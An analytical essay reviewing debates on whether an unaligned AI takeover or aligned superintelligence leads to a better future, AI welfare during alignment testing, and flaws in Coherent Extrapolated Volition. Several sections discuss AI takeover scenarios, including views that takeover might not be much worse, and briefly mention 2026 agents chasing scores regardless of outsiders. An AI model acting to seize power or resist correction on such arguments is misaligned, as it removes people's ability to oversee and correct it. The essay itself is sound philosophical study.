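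A reply to the forum question *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value* also expects most happiness to come from agents who value happiness and care how much of it there is. It guesses that humans are more likely than AIs to have such values. Some other theories define a good life by a list of things such as friendship and knowledge. The reply considers AIs even less likely to endorse these theories, because the lists seem specific to humans.

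### Drawing values from a hat

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a simple model to make the case for humans. In the model, a million sets of values are compatible with human moral ideas, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including Shah's. An aligned AI gives those 1,000 sets equal weight, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000.

An unaligned AI has some number S of these sets, picked at random. The chance that Shah's set is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. On average, then, his values get a weight of

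(S ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ S) = 1/1,000,000.

Alignment therefore makes Shah's values count for a thousand times as much, however many sets of values the AI holds. The same argument applies to utilitarianism, because we know that some humans are utilitarians, whereas an unaligned AI's values are a new random draw that may not include utilitarianism.

Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about future generations of humans, whose values are also unknown. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so the idea could easily die out. Shah said he would be worried if his descendants thought that "the only glory is in war", but he expects their values to be closer to his than an AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them.

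Barnett's stronger reply is that the draw may not be random. Wanting lots of good experiences is a simple idea, and many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at it independently. The small number of human utilitarians would then suggest that humans aren't unusually likely to become utilitarians. Shah thought people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and care about others who do. He expected AIs to be less utilitarian on average because they might lack one or both of these traits. If Barnett is right, Shah's factor of a thousand could almost disappear.

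Shah did agree with Barnett that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and he went further than Barnett's essay by calling it "plausibly negative". He objected mainly to using this uncertainty as an argument against slowing down.

### Which unaligned AI?

They also had different kinds of AI in mind. By "unaligned", Barnett meant an AI that doesn't fully share its maker's or user's preferences, much as an employee doesn't share all of the boss's. He assumed that companies would keep training their models to be helpful and well behaved even if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow. Shah replied that he might well agree if that was what Barnett meant, but that he would call it fairly successful alignment.

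Greenblatt compared human control with control by AIs that had seized power. If an AI seizes power, its developers must have failed to teach it not to, and they may have failed to teach it other things as well. So we should expect its values to be worse than those of a typical AI trained the same way.

This difference limits what Barnett's argument can show about the ranking. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he says he would happily bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as we do with children. To him, favouring "human values" over "AI values" seems largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. But an AI takeover, as we have defined it, leaves humans with effectively no power. Someone could welcome AIs as fellow citizens and still think that any AI willing to take everything by force would use it badly.

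One reader of this debate pointed out that alignment work changes the outcome only when developers would otherwise narrowly fail. Comparing aligned AI with these narrow failures is more favourable to unaligned AI, because a narrowly misaligned AI probably keeps some human values and so may do better than the average AI that takes over. But it may also do much worse, since it resembles the near misses that worry Tomasik.

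### How much better, in Greenblatt's view?

When Eric Neyman asked how aligned and unaligned worlds compare, Greenblatt gave rough fractions. Leaving trade aside, he wrote that human control "only loses like 1⁄3 of the value" compared with control by himself. He liked AI values less, "such that it's more like 1⁄9 of the value".

The wording is ambiguous, because the first fraction is something lost and the second seems to be something kept.

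| Reading | Human control keeps | AI control keeps | Human control is better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose a third, AI keeps a ninth | 2/3 | 1/9 | 6 |
| Humans keep a third, AI keeps a ninth | 1/3 | 1/9 | 3 |
| Humans lose a third, AI loses a ninth | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.75 |

The bottom reading implies that AI control is better than human control, which contradicts his statement that he likes AI values less. The top reading is the literal meaning of his first phrase. In the middle reading, each step down divides by three, which may be what he meant.

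He gave lower figures in the comments on Barnett's essay. There, control by other humans would divide the value by 5 to 20 (leaving 5–20%), and control by unaligned AI would divide it by 20 to 100 (leaving 1–5%). Human control is then four or five times as good, if we compare the two high ends or the two low ends. That ratio is fairly steady across his guesses, but the loss from a takeover varies. As a share of the value he'd expect from his own control, it is 56% on the literal reading, 22% on the middle one, and between 4% and 15% on the figures from the comments.

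Trade would narrow the ratio. If it added another ninth to both outcomes, human control would be 3.5 times as good on the literal reading and twice as good on the middle one. Greenblatt called all his numbers "incredibly unconfident". He also measures value by what he thinks he would endorse after long reflection, so a future under his own control would get the maximum score by definition. Barnett would presumably give different figures for the same futures.

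### Could humans change their minds later?

One reader of Barnett's essay thought total utilitarians should support alignment even if Barnett was right that it was about neutral. If humans stay in control and later discover that AIs would make better use of the universe, they can still hand over control, but an AI that has taken control is unlikely to give it back. Keeping humans in charge therefore preserves option value, the benefit of being able to choose after learning more.

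Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth. Suppose a future run by unaligned AI has an even chance of being worth 0.9 or nothing, which averages 0.45. A future run by humans is worth 0.4, so AI looks slightly better. But suppose that, if AI really is worth 0.9, humans have a probability c of finding this out and handing over control. Human control is then worth

0.4 + 0.5 × c × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.25·c.

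This is more than 0.45 if c is above 20%, so a modest chance of wise choices later is enough to reverse the ranking.

Barnett objected that this way of counting options arbitrarily favours the judgement of humans. If AI is delayed for long enough, everyone alive now will have died of old age, and other people will make the later choice. In his view, the current generation can choose only how it is replaced. It can die and leave the world to new humans, or build advanced AI, risk replacement by machines, and perhaps live much longer.

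His objection is stronger against delay than against alignment, because if people could align an AI without waiting, nobody would have to die to preserve the option. But it does reveal an assumption in the argument. As Greenblatt explained in the same discussion, human control preserves option value from your point of view only if you expect humanity to share enough of your outlook and choose sensibly. If people would spend everything on themselves whatever they learned, c would be close to zero.

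Greenblatt also thought Barnett's premises supported a more ambitious plan. If neither ordinary consumers nor default AIs would do much good with the universe, humanity should consider building a successor that people could agree was reasonable and good, and giving it most of the resources. That plan requires a lot of control over AIs' goals, so it gives a total utilitarian a reason to work on something close to alignment.

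Another reader suggested considering the options without favouring humans. A crude AI might kill everyone, or get the world stuck in a bad state, before anybody could build a better one, so even someone who would welcome machine successors should try to avoid a takeover by the first machine capable of it.

### Are people entitled to favour humans?

Some of Barnett's critics agree that they favour humans and see nothing wrong with it. One wrote that we share culture and genes with our descendants and have obligations to them through inheritance and long-standing agreements. On this view, we have no right to give away their influence to AIs, even if an impartial observer wouldn't mind.

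Barnett doubts that most people care very much about the species as such. He describes a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred extra years in utopia, after which humanity dies painlessly and friendly (or at least sentient) aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, but a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but in this example humanity survives only if everyone alive gives up a hundred good years and suffers through two terrible ones. People could care a great deal about the species and still choose the first future.

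*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against the impartial premise. If AIs can experience far more pleasure per watt than humans, it argues, total utilitarians would have to give them all the resources and leave humans with none. It calls the influence of such views inside AI companies an "insider threat", and cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than us. Its alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected, so parents can put their own children ahead of strangers and humans can put humanity ahead of machines.

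That is a reason to reject total utilitarianism, which few people accept anyway, but it doesn't show that Barnett is wrong about what total utilitarianism implies. The commentary's evidence about AI companies is mostly marriages, shared houses and past membership of the effective altruism movement, and the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

The choice may also be less stark than the AI Frontiers commentary suggests. A paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describes a compromise in which AIs with a huge capacity for happiness get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, which the commentary dismisses as a "terrarium". With 20 billion galaxies in reach, humans would get two million. An aligned superintelligence could divide resources this way if its operators wanted it to. That would give a total utilitarian nearly everything they want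 and still leave humans with far more than they have ever had. But the commentary is right that nobody can guarantee the compromise would hold.

### What evidence would help?

Barnett and his critics disagree about whether AIs would feel anything by default. Shah offered a specific reason for doubt. An animal's brain both acts and learns, and it uses pain to learn what to avoid. In AI training, a separate procedure usually adjusts the model after it has acted, and the model doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it may have no need for anything like pain or pleasure. Shah put the chance that some explanation of this kind is right at roughly 20%. Researchers could get direct evidence by working out what pain does in animal brains and looking for the same function inside AI systems.

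A separate question is how humans would spend cosmic wealth. Barnett notes that we are far richer than our ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of our income. Greenblatt points out that some of the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. Better records of giving at different levels of wealth would help a little, but donations to an opera house, for example, are weak evidence of whether the donor would use a galaxy's resources to create happy minds. Evidence on whether people run out of selfish uses for money would be more informative. One reader of Barnett's earlier essay thought they would, and expected moral goals to take up most resources once everyone was rich enough. Barnett replied that it's very unclear whether selfish desires can ever be satisfied.

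Greenblatt and Barnett disagree most deeply about reflection. Greenblatt cares about what he would consider good after becoming much wiser, and expects other thoughtful humans to reach similar views. Barnett doesn't believe in objective moral truth, and sees no reason why the many possible ways of reflecting should all lead to the same views. He also asked why, if reflection does lead different minds to similar views, it wouldn't do the same for AIs. Researchers could study whether people from different traditions agree more after long, well-informed discussion, and whether AI models with different training do too. If humans converged and AIs didn't, that would support Greenblatt. If humans and AIs all converged on the same views, it would matter much less who was in control at the start, as long as they did reflect.

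### Could a human takeover be worse?

So far, "aligned superintelligence" has meant a future in which humans in general stay in charge. But even an AI that is perfectly aligned in the narrow sense of intent alignment might help one person or a small group take over the world. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, tentatively concludes that this would be worse than a takeover by the AI itself.

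The note argues that the average AI lives up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both during their lives. Developers reward AIs for being honest and kind, and can watch what they do far more closely than any society watches its members. An AI able to seize the world would also be very competent, so it should avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats or dangerous new technologies. (A human ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.)

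But we need to compare the humans and the AIs who would seize power. We know roughly what humans want, and much less about what future AIs will want. This matters because the worst members of a varied group can be worse than the worst members of a uniform one, even if the varied group is better on average. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and both groups' scores follow bell curves. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans among them average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

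Forethought then questions this model. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it accepts correction and respects the law and other people's property. Developers might fail to instil this restraint but succeed in teaching an AI to care about human welfare. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI lacked restraint, but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals.

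A person who tried to seize control of the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI with alien goals would have no interest in revenge. A dictator with total security and unlimited wealth might become kinder, since many cruel acts are a means of getting or keeping power, but not if they enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

The note also gives a reason to doubt its own optimism about AI. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward efficiency, and relatively little from people who reward kindness. An AI that mainly aimed to make steady progress and waste nothing could use up much of the future on things no human would value. The incidents of 2026, in which agents pursued their tasks or scores with little regard for outsiders, make this concern more serious than it was when the note came out.

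Several readers disagreed with the conclusion. One argued that AIs often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a program meant to recognise tumours might learn to recognise the rulers that doctors place next to them. This reader argued that such goals could be very strange in a more complex system, and thought an AI was much more likely than a human to cause extinction, because hardly any human wants everyone else dead. Barnett replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a future conqueror who could replace everyone with more agreeable AIs might do so. The note's own arguments led another reader to think human takeover would be better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

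The comparison matters for the ranking only in proportion to how likely a human takeover is. Let B be the value of a future in which many people share control of aligned superintelligence, D its value under a dictator, and d the chance that alignment leads to a dictator. Then

A = (1 − d)·B + d·D.

If shared control is worth 0.6, a cruel dictator −0.2 and an AI takeover 0.1 (all invented values), aligned superintelligence is better than unaligned as long as d, the chance that it leads to the dictator, is below 62.5%. Someone could accept the note's conclusion and still want AI to be aligned if they thought shared control was reasonably likely. They would also have good reason to work on preventing coups.

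### Wronging the AIs we align

Alignment could also harm the AIs themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) tells the story of Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers, a fictional company called OpenMind, repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see whether she'll copy herself or attack her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They induce fear whenever she has forbidden thoughts, and put her through bereavement and betrayal to see if her goals survive. They delete the versions that fail, then sell her labour.

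The philosophers identify ten wrongs in this treatment: creating her for use, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her thoughts, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. Developers could easily commit most of them against more ordinary AI systems, because several are close to standard safety methods. For instance, testing whether an AI behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching requires deceiving it.

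Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind would give Emma a lot of pleasure to make up for all this, since people already prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives. Compensation also doesn't generally cancel a wrong. For example, having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. Pleasure for the final version of Emma wouldn't compensate the thousands of earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

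OpenMind might instead argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race that each uses as an excuse. OpenMind can't easily claim self-defence, since it chose to create the danger.

OpenMind might be able to design Emma to want her job, but it can't write her final values in from the start. It has to shape them through the long training process, so any consent she gives at the end comes from the treatment she is supposed to be consenting to. This makes her different from a space probe that philosophers have imagined, which longs from the start to dive into the sun and joyfully endorses its mission.

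The argument holds even if we are unsure whether Emma has moral interests. Her final round of group testing takes about ten billion years of subjective time, summed over many copies. If there is even a 1% chance that she matters as much as a human, this testing is equivalent, in expectation, to a hundred million years of human experience, or a million 100-year lives.

For a total utilitarian who expects happy minds to fill the galaxies, that is still tiny. Bostrom estimated 10³⁸ lives per century for a single supercluster. The treatment of AIs could change the value of an aligned future only if mistreatment continued on a cosmic scale, with trillions of servants whose owners didn't care whether they suffered. Barnett considers this possible. Greenblatt expects the welfare of working minds to matter little in the long run, and thinks AIs would probably fare worse under a misaligned AI than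 under humans. On views that forbid wronging some individuals to benefit others, however, the size of the future doesn't justify mistreating AIs.

Bradley and Saad say they aren't recommending wholly unaligned systems. An AI that escaped control would probably have been through much of the same treatment first, because its makers would have tried to align it and failed. The wrongs done in training are therefore little reason to prefer a takeover to aligned superintelligence. They count against building either, and they support Bradley and Saad's recommendation to delay such systems until somebody knows how to align them without mistreating them.

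## What would Coherent Extrapolated Volition produce, and how could it fail?

Someone has to decide whose wishes an aligned superintelligence follows, and people often wish for things they would later regret. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) to address both problems. The AI would do what everyone alive today would agree on wanting if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out the idea, and his later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, revised it.

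### Working out what one person wants

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were better informed.

The improved Fred knows more, has weighed more arguments, understands himself better, and has more self-control. Yudkowsky uses all four improvements in one example, in which Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people.

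1. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. If Fred understood himself better, he would know this too.
2. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, so his own principles condemn the plan.
3. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. With more knowledge he would stop believing in celestial beings, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would only get stronger.
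4. The AI works out what Fred would want if he hated less, as he wishes he did. This Fred is horrified by the plan.

Killing Steve is therefore Fred's decision but not his volition.

Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as somebody explained, but he might need years of education and argument to agree about Steve. Some extrapolations go so far that the present Fred couldn't understand the result. Yudkowsky would let these distant selves forbid things much more readily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. The AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

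Sometimes extrapolating a person's volition gives no definite answer. There may be a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can predict. Yudkowsky calls this "spread". Or you may want a banana only when you don't have one, which he calls "muddle".

### Combining everyone's wishes

The AI would extrapolate everybody's volition and act where the results agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference shared by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Under the 2004 proposal, it is also easier to block an action than to get one approved.

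The AI should not intervene where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. It would stop a paperclip maximiser, because nearly everyone would presumably want to be saved from one. It would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them. If people seemed to agree on nothing, then according to Arbital, the designers should assume the method of extrapolation was at fault and rethink it. They could safely do this only a few times, because after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

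The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose three people must decide whether to ban games with simulated creatures that can suffer. Each person has views on two principles, and more knowledge wouldn't change those views.

| | Simulated suffering matters | Fun never justifies suffering that matters | Ban the games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
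| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two procedures that treat the three people equally give opposite results on the ban. If the AI first works out what each person's principles imply and then combines the answers, the ban loses two to one. If it combines the principles first and then works out what they imply, the ban passes, because a majority accepts each principle.

Yudkowsky's own procedure mixes the two steps. He wants the AI to predict what people would think if they "had grown up farther together", rather than what each would conclude alone. Either Ann or Ben might then persuade the other, so the result also depends on how the AI models their conversations.

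Yudkowsky intends the first version of the procedure mainly to find out what sort of system people would want, and then to replace itself with that system. The replacement could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or nothing at all. He starts with a collective volition, instead of granting each person's extrapolated wishes separately, because a collective system can later decide to hand control to individuals. Once each person has a separate sphere of control, nobody has the authority to redraw the boundaries, so any mistake the programmers made in drawing them would be permanent.

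### Why CEV is the top reference point

Yudkowsky argues that if the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence, they shouldn't have given it their own values, because we would now be stuck with an ideal of glorious death in battle. They should have told it to find out what they would want after learning more. He thinks we should do the same, since we may be just as wrong about something. He regards counting everyone equally as about "the least jerky thing you can do" with so much power.

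People who disagree about ethics could also support CEV, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to do the experiment. But they might instead argue about how much weight to give each person. A commenter on the Arbital article imagined a rich person who wants influence to match present wealth, a traditionalist who wants to include the dead, and a parent of many children who wants to count future generations. The commenter added that equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which would make it harder to win their cooperation.

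Yudkowsky presents CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, and Soares assumes an AI with a very similar goal in his top row, where Strong Utopia is nearly certain. In Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, what you mean by "right" is what you would want after this kind of extrapolation. A future that followed everybody's extrapolated volition would therefore score 1 on your scale only if other people's extrapolated wishes matched yours. If humanity agreed on little beyond not wanting to die, the AI would protect people's lives and otherwise leave them to make their own way. The result might be closer to Soares's scenario in which humans never meet hostile aliens (0.21 or 0.48) than to his top row.

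Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets. A CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission without supervision, and its instructions contain phrases like "know more" that are hard to define. He thinks the first powerful AI should instead carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that CEV might then be the goal of the second.

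### The parliament and the fanatic

"Act where wishes agree" is too vague to program. For a more exact rule, the Arbital article turned to a proposal that Bostrom originally made for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In an imaginary parliament, delegates for each theory bargain and then vote. They have to bargain as though a lottery will pick the winning vote, although no lottery takes place. A large faction therefore can't ignore a small one, because it has to assume the small one might win.

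In parliamentary CEV, or PCEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Yudkowsky liked this because it protects minorities with strong feelings. Vegans could stop the mistreatment of animals even if heavily outnumbered, since hardly anyone would feel strongly about continuing it once superintelligence had made everyone rich.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the same rule gives an advantage to people who want to hurt others. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise, and want the AI to inflict it. The other delegates must treat that punishment as a real possibility, so they will give up a great deal to avoid it.

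A parliament of four ordinary people and one fanatic who cares only about punishment shows how this works. The numerical values are invented, with a world without any AI set at 0.

| Outcome | Value to each ordinary voter | Value to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −10 | 5 |
| Greatest punishment | −100 | 10 |
| Lottery if talks fail | −19.2 | 2 |

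If talks fail, there is an 80% chance of a good future and a 20% chance of the greatest punishment. The expected value of this lottery is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2 for an ordinary voter and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the fanatic. The lesser punishment is better than the lottery for all five, so their delegates can agree to it. The AI then punishes four people who would each have been better off if nobody had built it.

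Even skilful bargaining would leave the others with an outcome they value below zero. The mildest deal the fanatic would accept is a 40% chance of the lesser punishment, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. The others value this deal at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4.

The fanatic benefits from this, but adding a second fanatic can change that. Suppose two of the five belong to rival sects and each wants to punish everyone else. The lottery is now worth −39.4 to each ordinary voter and −18 to each fanatic, so all five would rather have no AI than have the talks break down. The delegates could then accept a deal that was worse for everyone than no AI, if they couldn't choose to switch the AI off.

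### How many fanatics would it take?

In a parliament of billions, the danger depends on how rare fanatics are and how bad the worst punishment is. Let f be the fanatics' share of the population. If the worst punishment is H times as bad as the good future is good, the lottery is worth (1 − f) − f·H to everyone else. It falls below zero when

f > 1 ÷ (1 + H).

| How bad the worst is (H) | Share of fanatics that makes the lottery worse than no AI |
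|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million, or about 8,000 people |

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point in a 2023 note added to the Arbital article, and used the third row to explain it. If 1% of people want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future" by demanding all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. He agreed that this was more than enough reason to drop the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV. He now thinks people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, however long they deliberate.

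Several readers doubted that the flaw would matter in practice. One guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after real reflection, and thought that true fanatics are rare and that minds designed for happiness might feel joy as intensely as pain. If so, we would be near the top of the table, where 1% of fanatics could extract very little. Cederborg replied that the problem doesn't depend on religion, because in any group the rule gives the most power to whoever is most determined to hurt others. He also expects a superintelligence to be very good at inventing punishments, which would raise H and make even a handful of fanatics dangerous.

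The reader could be right about reflection, but nobody can check this before the AI runs. The safeguard is weak because it fails if even one person in a million is incurably cruel.

However, the flaw is in the bargaining rule, which CEV doesn't have to use. The 2004 version gives opposition more weight than support, and a small group's wish to torment everyone else would meet overwhelming opposition. But Yudkowsky had begun to back away from those rules before he finished the paper, because a system that needs near-unanimity to act might be unable to correct its own mistakes.

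### Can a different rule fix it?

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, went through the obvious repairs and found a fault in each.

Without the lottery, the largest faction has no reason to bargain. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI makes the 49% suffer. Human majorities seldom go that far, partly because oppressing people takes effort and is risky, but a superintelligence could do it for them with no effort or risk on their part.

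The parliament could instead consider only changes that make nobody worse off, but with billions of people, there are no such changes. Somebody will object to whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing.

Another option is to rescale everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount across all the options, and then add them up. This gives control to the most single-minded person. Suppose there are N options and Bob values only one of them. After rescaling, the gap between his favourite and everything else is about √N, while someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of 2. Bob therefore outvotes √N ÷ 2 such people, or 50 billion if there are 10²² options. A superintelligence choosing what successor to build could easily have that many options.

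Cederborg suggests giving people a say over other people's preferences about them. The AI should ignore a preference about Steve unless it reflects concern for his welfare or he approves of the AI taking it into account. This would exclude the fanatics' wish to punish Steve before the bargaining starts.

Cederborg thinks this rule is incompatible with any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV for humanity. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. Dave and the others disagree about nothing else, and nobody has any views about personal freedom. An AI that obeys the group would change Dave, while one that follows Cederborg's rule would not.

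The example proves that the two goals are different, but it leaves out the most obvious protection, which is people's views about personal freedom. Most people have such views, and CEV would include them. The example therefore shows that CEV can't guarantee Dave's safety, not that CEV would probably harm him. The rule also needs a careful definition of "about Steve". If Steve wants to torture digital minds on his own computer, other people's wish to stop him is partly about Steve and partly about his victims.

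### Studying goals before anyone uses them

The Arbital article dates from 2016, so the flaw in its parliament went unnoticed for about seven years. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (Cederborg and Chi, 2024) concludes that somebody should be looking for such flaws full time. Alignment target analysis is the study of what would happen if a project succeeded in giving an autonomous AI its intended goal. It can reduce the danger without finding a good goal, because people are less likely to build a system once they know what is wrong with it.

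Many researchers want to build an obedient AI first, use it to stop dangerous projects, and then take as long as they need to settle this question. Cederborg and Chi doubt that the people in charge would have that long. If a coalition of rival governments controlled the obedient AI, some members might want to settle the future before an election removed them, and a shrinking majority might want to act while it still had the votes. AI assistants might not help enough either. To help us work out what we want as a group, an assistant would already need a way to handle disagreements between us, and choosing one is much of the original problem.

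One commenter replied that armed forces and governments would be extremely reluctant to hand power irreversibly to an AI, even one that shared their values. Another said that nobody should ever build an autonomous AI of this kind. A third expected AIs' actual goals to develop from documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in which companies describe how their models should behave. A researcher who works on mathematical versions of CEV wrote that there was no need to combine the volitions of billions of people. An AI could follow the extrapolated volition of one person, or a small group, who wanted everyone's values satisfied. That avoids the parliament, but it relies on those few people to choose a fair way of satisfying everyone and to still want that after extrapolation.

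### Would people agree after reflection?

CEV would give an AI much guidance only if people's wishes grow more alike as they learn and think. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's own argument for distrusting AI, which is that human value is fragile, so a powerful optimiser whose goal is even slightly wrong may produce a worthless future. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with lives spent in a perfect simulation. If they still felt that way after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to put their values in the same category as a paperclip maximiser's.

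Small differences in values can also grow. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all agree that you shouldn't steal from the poor, because everyday cases like this shaped all their views, but with unlimited power they would build very different worlds. Even classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would disagree, despite having much in common. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Many people also want good things for themselves and their own families, and knowing more wouldn't make them all want the same things.

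Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they controlled the future, and he considers the fragility argument open to question. But he argues that anyone who uses it against AIs has to explain why it doesn't apply to other people.

Disagreement does less damage under CEV than it would if one person took control, because the AI is supposed to hold back where people disagree. Holding back works better when each person can have what they want, as with pizza toppings, than when they want incompatible things, such as a galaxy full of bliss and the same galaxy empty. Dividing up the galaxies would satisfy people who care only about their own share, but a negative utilitarian would still object to what others did with theirs.

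In a companion essay, Carlsmith argues that liberal societies already have some experience with this. He imagines law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but most would agree it's none of their business. He calls the urge to interfere a "meddling preference", and thinks respecting other people's boundaries is as much a part of human values as wanting a good universe. He also rejects simply adding up everyone's preferences, partly because that would count the preferences of sadists. But boundaries have exceptions. You can't abuse your children at home, and he thinks you shouldn't be allowed to abuse digital minds on your computer either. People would still have to agree on the exceptions, which brings back part of the problem CEV was meant to solve.

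### Different routes, different destinations

Even one person might not have a single extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who needs years of teaching before he could design an AI. Chance events during those years would probably lead different versions of Fred to design different AIs. Soares has predicted that the goals of early AIs will depend heavily on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts, and Carlsmith points out that human minds are just as messy. The books you read first, or the friends you argue with, could determine which moral view you reach, and whichever one you reached might seem right to you.

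CEV's partial answer to this is that the AI could run the extrapolation many times with different chance events and see how often the results agree. If Fred always ends up rejecting murder, but is equally likely to become a Buddhist or a utilitarian, the AI can prevent the murder and leave the other choice to Fred.

This doesn't help with choices the programmers make before the first run, such as how to model conversations or whether to combine principles or conclusions. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that different starting rules might settle into different final systems, each best by its own standards. He wasn't very troubled by this so long as the result was a nice place to live, and he noted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change the future too.

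Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future before the AI was switched on and answer only yes or no. But he is sure that something in any good future would horrify us, as much of modern life would have horrified Americans in 1800. The ancient Greeks might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. Without a judge, though, a programming error could go unnoticed until it was too late. A judge could probably recognise a disaster such as a universe of paperclips, but might not be able to tell moral progress from moral error.

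### Animals and digital minds have no vote

CEV extrapolates only living humans. Animals and digital minds count to the extent that humans, after reflection, would care about them.

The Arbital article gives several reasons for leaving animals out. If we ought to care about animals, our extrapolated selves will know it, and if we oughtn't, giving animals a vote would make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as becoming gods and ruling over other suffering animals. Finally, animals can't object to the project or fight over it, so leaving them out doesn't cause a conflict between people. This last reason is about avoiding conflict, not fairness. Yudkowsky includes infants, who can't object either, partly because ignoring them would be unkind and partly because their relatives might take offence.

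He does consider what would happen if 90% of humanity turned out to be content to own artificial people and hurt them. His proposed check works like this:

1. Extrapolate everyone on Earth.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, and let them accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
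4. Let the contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The third step would also remove Cederborg's fanatics, but only if the contributors had rejected the first result. If they decided through the same kind of parliament, a single fanatic among them might be able to bargain for approval. Dropping the lottery would also take away the power it gave a vegan minority to protect animals.

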